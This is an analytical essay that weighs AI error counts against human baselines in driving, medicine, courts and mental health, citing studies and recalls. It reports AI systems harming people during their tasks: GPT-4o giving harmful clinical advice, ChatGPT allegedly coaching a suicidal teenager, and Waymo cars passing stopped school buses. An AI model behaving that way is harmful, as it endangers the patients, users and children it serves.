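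All of this evidence comes from Waymo, which sells the rides, but outsiders can check much of it. US rules require operators to report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the mileage and case numbers behind its results. Its researchers have also published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their first comparison, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes overall. A second comparison covered 56.7 million miles and again found the largest reduction at intersections. The paper itself compares the mix of crash types without using mileage and reports that the two methods agree in direction, but the mix can't show whether there are fewer crashes in total.

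Insurance claims are a better check, because they don't depend on what the police wrote down. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain very little of its advantage.

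Hawkins (2026) reported in March that some safety advocates considered Waymo's data incomplete. In June 2025, Waymo changed its public page to focus on the most severe outcomes, but anyone can still download the figures for minor crashes (Waymo, 2025).

The count of serious crashes can also be incomplete, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes over its first 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and 94% fewer over 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Both percentages work out to about three crashes, the same as the latest figure, so the last 100 million miles seem to have added none. The reason may be good driving, luck or police reports that are still outstanding. Three more serious crashes would double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

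None of this evidence covers other companies' cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers and found a lower crash rate for Waymo but a much higher one for Cruise. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

Waymo's comparison is still the closest any field has come to a true human baseline. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers over miles driven in the same neighbourhoods. The difficulty is similar apart from the hour of the day, and the definitions of a serious crash nearly match. The comparison covers only surface streets in five areas with little snow, and it can't yet be extended to freeways or to deaths.

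### Medicine

The best medical evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to a system in which software determined whether each scan needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women.

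The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%.

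In mammography screening, radiologists with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (81%), while pairs of radiologists without it found 262 of 355 (74%), according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Radiologists with AI also had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

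The difference between 81% and 74% needs careful interpretation because the totals of 420 and 355 include the cancers that screening found. The two groups were almost the same size and randomly assigned, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared later, and those women may do better because of earlier treatment. Others might never have caused any trouble. The European position paper argues that the benefit is genuine, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but two years is too short to show whether fewer women die.

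Language models have a weaker record so far. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. The tool shows green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before going on.

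*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where officers had the tool. By the study's figures, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14, which implies that officers without AI made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in roughly 55%. However, 3.8% of patients in the AI group later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians also judged only what the officers had written down, so if the tool prompted officers to write fuller notes, it could have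 improved the scores without improving the care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of patient outcomes in the same clinics. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinical officers did not (2.0%).

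Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers reverses the direction of the result. The odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two groups were spread very unevenly. For example, one clinic supplied 585 patients to the group without AI and only 90 to the group with it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients. As in the earlier study, the notes improved with AI. The odds that reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher.

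The trial also offers a rare comparison of the tool's advice with the officers' response. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their choice unjustified in 716. So the advice was sound much more often than the officers' response. But the sample included only cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, so it excluded anything that both the officer and the tool overlooked.

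*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports more worrying results for AI of this kind. In a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, the AI gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, most often about medication. Clinicians adopted that advice at least partly in 59% of those cases, or about one visit in 22 overall. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice, which may reflect luck or the fact that most illnesses in primary care are mild. A complete comparison would also need the share of visits in which clinicians without AI would have chosen something equally harmful, which the Penda figures suggest is not small.

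### Counting harmful advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems working without a doctor. They built 100 cases from real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Doing or omitting an action counted as a severe error only if all three physicians agreed that it could cause severe harm.

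The share of cases with at least one such error ranged from 2.9% (about one in 34) for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system was therefore better than no advice, which matters to patients who would wait months for a specialist.

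These are potential harms, and the real number would be lower because a second doctor might catch the omission or the patient might come back when the symptoms got worse. The 2.9% therefore can't be compared with Newman-Toker and colleagues' 4.4% for dangerous diseases, which is an estimate of actual deaths and disabilities.

Fortunately, Wu and colleagues gave the same cases to 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources the physician liked. The score combined precision, *P* (the share of recommended actions that experts thought appropriate), with recall, *R* (the share of appropriate actions that the plan included):

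$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a plan lists ten actions, eight of them appropriate, and omits eight others that the patient needed, then *P* is 0.8, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. The actual scoring gives more weight to actions with more serious consequences.

Physicians with access to AI scored higher than those without it, but lower than many AI systems alone. Some hardly used the model, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. In many cases, physicians left out appropriate suggestions from the model. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's, which suggests that the physicians and the model made partly different mistakes.

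This is the most direct comparison between AI and doctors in any of these studies, and it favours the AI, though the method may have helped the AI. Language models generated the list of possible actions and physicians then checked it, so it may omit good ideas that only a doctor would have. The automated grader also often counted a step as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. This could lower doctors' scores more, since they tend to write briefly for colleagues who will understand, while chatbots tend to spell everything out. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by asking both for complete plans, but habits are hard to change in six cases. The grader seems reliable, since it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.80 against 0.78.

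In these cases, a doctor had also already written down the relevant facts, whereas ordinary patients have to work out for themselves which facts matter. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which members of the public made no better decisions about medical symptoms with AI than with other methods, such as an internet search. A model can do well on a doctor's summary and still be of little help to a patient who doesn't think to mention an important symptom, such as a stiff neck.

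In medicine, no study has compared AI alone with doctors on matched patients under matched conditions and measured what happened to the patients. MASAI and the Penda trial used random assignment to match patients and conditions, and they measured patient outcomes, but both tested people working with AI. NOHARM tested AI alone on the same cases as physicians, but its outcome was a score. It is therefore unknown whether AI alone would harm fewer patients than the doctors who now treat them.

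### The courts

The best-known comparison between judges and an algorithm concerns bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used more than 750,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not come back to court. The algorithm, a statistical model far simpler than today's language models, predicted that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

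Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail reduced failures to appear by up to about 25% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to about 42% with no increase in failures to appear.

Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because outcomes exist only for the people judges released. Suppose a judge jails a man whom the algorithm would have released. He can't miss his court date, so nobody will know whether the algorithm was right about him. It is risky to assume that he would have behaved like released men with similar records, because the judge may have seen something the record leaves out, such as the man shouting in the courtroom that he would never come back.

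Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem. New York assigns cases to judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail, and the researchers compare failures among the remaining 80 with failures among the strict judges' 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so the researchers never have to guess what a jailed person would have done. The algorithm's group had clearly fewer failures, so its advantage isn't just a product of missing outcomes.

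However, the method can test whether the algorithm chooses better only when it jails more people than a lenient judge does. The estimate of 42% fewer people in jail still relies partly on assumptions about what happens when the algorithm releases people whom every judge would have jailed. Judges may also care about things the algorithm did not predict. If a judge jails a man who is sure to return to court but has threatened his wife, the decision counts as a mistake on this measure. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other outcomes, including violent crime, and the algorithm still did better. The comparison matches exposure and difficulty well, but the outcome is only part of what a judge should consider.

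More recent experiments have used language models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. A judge who simply applies the law should follow precedent and ignore sympathy for the defendant. GPT-4o did so, while the human judges were more easily swayed by sympathy.

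Whether this makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on what judges are for. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reprints a newspaper column suggesting that the result could show either human fallibility or superior human wisdom. If sympathy is a bias, the judges made errors and the model didn't, but a judge who responds to sympathy may be correcting a rule that is too harsh for the case. In a lecture covered by the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon. The experiment was also small, with only about eight of the 31 judges seeing each of the four versions, and it tested a single unusual case in which nothing was at stake.

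Real courts can't provide a better comparison yet, because judges seldom give AI much of a role. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 61.6% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% used one daily. Fewer than a quarter of the judges surveyed responded, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

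Posner and Saran matched exposure and difficulty almost perfectly by giving the model and the judges the same papers, but they had no correct answer to mark them against. They also tested an appeal on a point of law, not how well a model would decide whether someone is guilty. Nobody has yet checked an AI judge's verdicts the way lawyers and courts have re-examined American death sentences.

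## Does the volume argument apply to humanity as a whole?

If a large number of failures is enough reason to reject a decision-maker, it is enough to reject humanity as well as AI. Anyone who accepts human doctors and drivers despite their total errors needs a reason other than the count to reject AI. The most important such reason is that AI can add decisions to the ones people already make, so total errors can rise even if AI errs less often than people do.

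The parity argument runs as follows:

1. A large enough expected number of failures makes a decision-maker unacceptable, however low its failure rate.
2. Humanity makes so many decisions that its expected number of failures is very large.
3. Humanity is therefore unacceptable.
4. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must give up premise 1, and without premise 1 the number of failures is not enough to condemn an AI system either.

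The volume argument assumes premise 1, and the totals for hospitals and roads support premise 2. A critic of AI could object that humanity isn't a decision-maker, because no one decides for humanity as a whole. But a patient who gets the wrong drug is harmed just as much whether the mistake came from one of ten million separate people or from a single decision-maker.

Philosophers have debated a similar comparison. Zerilli and colleagues claimed in 2019 that critics shouldn't demand more transparency from AI than from people, whose decisions are also opaque. Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that the hidden processes behind human decisions are more stable, uniform and safe than those behind AI decisions. For example, no person would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some researchers fear that an AI might do so as a strange way of fulfilling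 its instructions.

Hill gives no data on how often AI fails in ways that people never would, but a few enormous failures could raise an AI's average harm per error far above people's. That is a good reason to worry about the AI, but it doesn't support premise 1, which is only about the number of failures.

### What a count leaves out

In September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, roughly estimated how many ChatGPT users die by suicide (Fortune, 2025). He said about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week. If 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and died anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said.

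The same multiplication gives 1,500 for any product that a tenth of those people use, such as a brand of phone. The result would be the same whether ChatGPT made its users safer, put them at greater risk or had no effect. To find out which, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

Defenders of AI can misuse totals as well. In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) describes the "sheer size fallacy". In one of his examples, which Curry (2013) reprinted on a blog, someone tells people to accept exposure to a chemical because lightning is a greater risk, although nobody can choose between the two. Hansson argues that comparing two risks can directly guide a decision only if they are alternatives in that decision, so a pesticide should be compared with whatever could replace it.

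By this rule, "cars kill more people than chatbots" does not defend chatbots. Human driving is a fair comparison for a driverless taxi because the passenger would otherwise ride with a human driver. The parity argument removes one bad reason for rejecting AI systems, but whether to accept a particular system still depends on the alternatives.

### Is humanity's record acceptable?

Some people would accept that humanity should be condemned. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that Western societies are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large in scale, and if many members of society are responsible for it. His examples involve harm to around a million people a year, or something morally comparable.

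The first of Williams's two arguments is that nearly every past society had terrible moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it is naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right.

The other argument is that there are many ways to be badly wrong. A society might be mistaken about prisons, world poverty, abortion or the killing of animals for food, among other things. Suppose someone is 95% confident about each of 15 independent practices that it isn't a catastrophe. The probability that none of them is comes to

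$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

so at least one catastrophe is more likely than not. Williams considers these figures conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. A country can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the chance of avoiding every one would fall to 25%. But moral beliefs also depend on one another, and if all 15 judgments stood or fell together, the chance of avoiding every mistake would be 95%. The calculation is a good reason to take the worry seriously, but 46% is not a measurement. Williams also assumes that some moral claims are true whatever a society believes, and readers who deny this can reject both arguments.

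Totals of slips such as misread doses might also amount to a moral catastrophe, though Williams's case against humanity doesn't rest on them. Road deaths are serious, and 1.19 million a year worldwide is enough to meet his standard for scale. Responsibility is also widespread, since voters and drivers tolerate existing roads and speed limits. But the deaths are a wrong only if people could have prevented them without giving up too much, and we can't tell that from the number of deaths. For example, the death rate from anaesthesia in the early 1980s looks bad now because doctors later found safer methods.

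An unacceptable human record would do little to support the volume argument. Nobody can withdraw humanity from use, so the remedy is to improve its decisions or hand some of them to something better. A terrible human record in some task makes a more reliable AI more valuable there, but it doesn't excuse an AI that is equally bad. Williams's remedy is for societies to learn faster and stay flexible enough to correct mistakes once they recognise them, because they can't guard against every possible mistake separately.

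In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) suggests that people may judge AI more harshly to make humanity look innocent. He calls this habit "us-washing" and argues that AI's faults are our own. Some critics may well have this motive, but they could still be right about a particular chatbot. If Harcourt is right, some of AI's failures also belong in humanity's total, because people built the systems and chose to use them.

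### ChatGPT users at risk of suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) put the user base at more than 800 million a week, so the estimate implies at least 1.2 million people. This is the number of people who may have needed a good answer. The number of failures also depends on how often ChatGPT answered badly.

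Much of the 1.2 million reflects how common suicidal thoughts are in the population. In its survey for 2025, the US health agency SAMHSA (2026) asked more than 60,000 people about the past year. Rethink Mental Illness' *Rates of people living with a common mental health condition* (2025) gives a yearly figure for England, and *The prevalence of suicidal ideation and depression among primary care patients* gives figures for a two-week period in South Korea.

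| Group | Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | one week | 0.15% |
| US adults | made a suicide plan | one year | 1.8% |
| US adults | serious thoughts of suicide | one year | 5.3% |
| People in England aged 16 to 74 | suicidal thoughts | one year | 6.7% |
| South Korean general population | suicidal thoughts | two weeks | 7.7% |
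| South Korean clinic patients | suicidal thoughts | two weeks | 18.3% |

The ChatGPT figure is by far the lowest, but it covers only one week, counts only people who show signs of planning or intent, and misses anyone who doesn't mention their plans to ChatGPT. It therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT users are less distressed than other people.

The US figure for plans is the closest match, and it can be roughly converted to a weekly rate. If each person who made a plan did so once and was at risk for a single week, about 0.035% of adults would be at risk in any given week (1.8% divided by 52). If the risk lasted four weeks, the share would be 0.14%, almost the same as OpenAI's figure. But this comparison assumes that everyone at risk tells ChatGPT. If only one in ten did, the expected share for a group with average risk would be 0.014%, about a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

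Distressed people may be more likely to use a chatbot, just as sick people are more likely to visit a clinic. The South Korean patients reported suicidal thoughts more than twice as often as the general population, but that doesn't show that clinics caused the difference.

OpenAI's detection system also flags some people by mistake. Suppose 0.10% of users were at risk, and the system flagged all of them along with 0.05% of everyone else. It would report about 0.15%, and a third of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

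The share of bad responses is harder still to find. OpenAI estimated that its latest update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%. But it published no rate for ordinary use before or after the update, so the cut could have been from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. OpenAI also tested the models on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The updated model met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version, but OpenAI says the error rates on these conversations don't represent average use.

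These gaps greatly affect the total. OpenAI found possible signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, or about 1.5 million a day if users were sending three billion. A failure rate of 9%, as on the difficult tests, would mean 135,000 bad responses a day, while a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,500. Even a reliable count of bad responses could miss failures that build up over a long conversation. OpenAI has since described recognising risks that only become clear over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

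A human baseline would require knowing how often friends, doctors and crisis-line staff respond badly to similar messages. OpenAI published no such comparison. Researchers could give the same conversations to people in each group and ask clinicians to rate the replies without knowing who wrote them. They would need many conversations and several raters, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

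A person's risk before a conversation is separate from the quality of the answer they get, and the difference has already come up in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. His earlier risk is relevant to whether he would have died anyway, but it doesn't refute the allegation about what ChatGPT told him, since a doctor can give terrible advice to a patient who was already in danger.

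### Nobody chose to release humanity

The company that makes an AI system can decide not to release it. Fortune (2025) reported accusations, made in connection with lawsuits against OpenAI, that the company had rushed its GPT-4o model to market without adequate safeguards. Nobody had to make such a decision about humanity, so perhaps people must live with the human total of errors, whereas a company chose to cause the AI total.

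But people do decide how many human decisions to allow. Suppose a state licenses 100,000 new drivers who each drive 12,000 miles a year. At the US average of one death per 83 million miles, the state can expect about 14 deaths a year, and probably more because the drivers are inexperienced. Officials know this and issue the licences anyway, because people need to travel. Hospitals make a similar choice when they let junior doctors prescribe drugs.

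The choice to release a product still matters. Hansson points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that two risks with the same expected harm may not be equally acceptable, because it matters whether people expose themselves or others to danger for their own gain. A company that profits from a risk to its users therefore has more to justify than a climber who risks only her own life, and this is equally true of a bus company that hires human drivers.

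The company can also often reduce the harm before release. If OpenAI could have made its October update earlier, about two-thirds of the bad responses on suicide and self-harm before then were avoidable. Even if a chatbot does better than the average friend, its maker could still be at fault for leaving out an easy safeguard. This is the best part of the objection, but it depends on what the company could have prevented, and it would apply equally to a product with a thousand users or a billion.

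### One model and a whole profession

Humanity as a whole is too broad a comparison for most AI systems. A model that reads all of a country's scans does the work of that country's radiologists, so its total number of errors should be compared with theirs. The errors of drivers and judges are irrelevant, and so is the small total of any one radiologist. This objection narrows the parity argument but doesn't defeat it, because a whole profession also makes many errors.

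People may find the right comparison unnatural. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) argue in *The AI Double Standard* that humans judge all AIs for the actions of one. By contrast, patients who hear about one surgeon's fatal mistake seldom stop trusting all surgeons.

The average for a profession can mislead too. If half of a country's radiologists miss 2% of cancers and the other half miss 8%, a model that misses 5% matches the profession's average, assuming both halves see the same number of cancers. Replacing the weaker radiologists with the model would prevent three missed cancers in every 100, but replacing the stronger ones would add three.

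*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) therefore compares an AI with the best human reasonably available to make the decision, who is often the person it replaces. The paper adds that a slightly less accurate AI can be worth using if it is much cheaper or faster, for instance because the savings could pay for better treatment of more serious diseases.

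### Replacing decisions and adding them

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that AI takes over decisions people would otherwise make. It may also make decisions that nobody would have made without it. Suppose people make 1,000 decisions with a 10% error rate, and an AI with a 5% error rate takes over 300 of them. If the AI then makes 1,000 further decisions, total errors end up higher than they were at the start:

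| | Human errors | AI errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make all 1,000 decisions | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI takes over 300 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| AI also makes 1,000 new decisions | 70 | 65 | 135 |

The overall error rate falls from 10% to 6.75%, but there are now 2,000 decisions. In general, if people's error rate is $e_H$, the AI's is $e_A$, and the AI replaces *R* decisions and adds *A*, the change in total errors is

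$$A\,e_A - R\,(e_H - e_A)$$

At these rates, total errors rise once the AI adds more decisions than it replaces, which here means more than 300. If the AI's error rate were 1%, it could add nine decisions for every one it replaced without raising total errors.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) describes an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Naito argues that where errors can cause severe harm, what people can tolerate depends on the absolute number of serious failures. This is the strongest case for the volume argument, because the capacity to deal with failures may not grow with the number of decisions. A hospital with beds for 100 injured patients can't treat 150, even if the agency also approved more good products.

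However, the new decisions may also do good. Of the 1,000 that the AI added, 950 were right and 50 were wrong. If each right decision does one unit of good compared with no decision, the additions are worthwhile as long as each error does less than 19 units of harm. Restaurant recommendations would pass that test easily, but unsupervised prescriptions for dangerous drugs might not. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that developers can compare an AI with the procedure it replaces, but that deciding how accurate it must be for a new procedure requires more of a value judgment.

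Public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, face this choice with video evidence. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that a case which once had a single dashcam video may now have twelve streams of footage. Software that searches them might miss the decisive few seconds, and checking its work would mean watching everything. If the lawyer would otherwise have watched all the footage, the client could lose the case because of such a miss. If she had no time to watch any of it, the client is probably no worse off, and the software might find something useful.

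Mental health is a less clear case. SAMHSA found that only 50.9% of US adults with a mental illness received treatment in the past year, and 61.4% of those who gave reasons for going without thought it would cost too much. Some of them would get no help otherwise, so a conversation with a chatbot doesn't replace any. Others might talk to the chatbot and put off seeing a doctor, which would be better. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these groups.

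The decisions an AI adds can also reduce human errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even an imperfect AI can make a system safer by checking people's work. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 human decisions, of which 100 are wrong. It catches 50 of the errors, misses the other 50, and raises false alarms about 45 correct decisions, so it makes 95 errors itself. If people fix the 50 errors it caught and wrongly change five of the 45 correct decisions, 55 decisions end up wrong instead of 100. The gain would be smaller if people ignored good advice, as clinical officers in the Penda trial often did.

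## Does it matter that copies of one AI system make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes don't change the expected number of errors from an AI system, but they can cause errors to cluster in time or affect the same people repeatedly. Clustering does extra harm when hospitals, roads or courts can't handle many failures at once. Shared software alone doesn't cause clustering, because a fault produces an error only when a copy receives the input that triggers it.

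### How correlation spreads out the total

Let *X* be the number of errors in *N* decisions, each with the same probability *p* of going wrong. The expected number is *Np*, whether or not the errors are correlated. The variance, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that average, is

$$\text{Var}(X) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two decisions. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the typical distance from the average.

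A single decision has variance $p(1-p)$, and there are *N* of them, which gives the part outside the brackets. Each decision also forms a pair with each of the *N* − 1 others, and every such pair adds $\rho p(1-p)$. Since the number of pairs grows with the square of *N*, even a tiny correlation dominates the variance in a large system. For a million decisions with *p* = 0.001:

| Correlation | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
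|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 32 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | about 3,160 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 31,600 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between decisions makes the standard deviation of the error count a hundred times larger, and more than three times the average. With that correlation, if one decision has failed, the chance that another fails rises only from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Because the count can't fall below zero, totals that vary this much must usually be low and occasionally far above average. For example, there could be ten days without an error and then 11,000 errors on the eleventh.

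When errors are correlated, making more decisions doesn't reduce this variation relative to the average. If errors are independent, the standard deviation falls from about 3% of the average for a million decisions to 0.3% for 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 316% of the average in both cases.

### When bunching does more harm

If every error costs $100 regardless of the others, 1,000 errors a day for eleven days cost $1.1 million, the same as 11,000 errors on a single day. In that case, correlation between errors doesn't change the expected harm.

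Suppose instead that the errors are wrongful refusals of a welfare benefit, and a tribunal can hear 2,000 appeals a day. A refusal that the tribunal reverses at once costs the claimant $100, while one that has to wait costs $500 because rent falls due in the meantime. At 1,000 refusals a day, the tribunal keeps up and the harm is $100,000 a day. If eleven days' worth of refusals arrive on one day, 9,000 of the 11,000 have to wait and the harm is $4.7 million, or about $427,000 a day over the eleven days. The error rate is the same, but the harm has more than quadrupled. Hospital beds and tow trucks can run out in the same way.

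Mistakes sometimes do less harm when they are bunched together. Four stalled cars on one street may do less harm than one on each of four streets, because once three have blocked the street, a fourth makes little difference.

### Why identical copies don't always fail together

Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, but their errors can still occur independently of one another. Suppose every copy of a model that checks prescriptions always overlooks a dangerous combination of two drugs, and one prescription in 1,000 contains that pair. The patients who need those two drugs fall ill for unrelated reasons, so the errors come at scattered times. A million prescriptions will produce about 1,000 errors, with a standard deviation of about 32. Pharmacists who each made errors on a random one in 1,000 prescriptions would produce totals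 with the same average and spread.

For errors to cluster, the decisions must share something that varies. It may be the error rate itself, if nobody knows it in advance. Suppose one software release in 11 has a fault that makes it fail in 1.1% of decisions, and the others have no faults. Before a release, the expected error rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be 0% or 1.1%. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unknown rate and the decisions fail independently once the rate is fixed, the correlation is

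$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}$$

which here comes to 0.01. The errors of a bad release needn't fall on the same day. They may continue at a steady pace until somebody notices, and anyone who already knew about the fault would treat them as independent. This kind of correlation partly reflects ignorance, so better testing can reduce it.

Errors can also cluster because one event gives every copy the same difficult input at once, or because one person deals with the same system repeatedly.

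### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis had a bad software release, dated 20 August 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon. The software already had a feature to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classed a waiting Waymo as an obstacle to the bus, which triggered the older feature and sent the car past the bus.

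All 3,067 cars that could drive themselves had the fault, but the situations that triggered it came up at unrelated times, as with the two drugs. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars dealt safely with thousands of school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If that was already true in the autumn, the citations amount to fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, though some illegal passes probably went unpunished.

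When a Waymo passes a stopped school bus, that is evidence about every car with the same software, whereas we learn little about other human drivers when one of them does it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation based on a single media report from Atlanta. Given the distance Waymo's cars had driven, the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

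Because the cars shared software, Waymo could also correct the fault centrally, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The update may not have worked. By late January, Austin's school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

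At least one of the later incidents involved a different mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin one morning in January 2026 and sent a question to a remote employee in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

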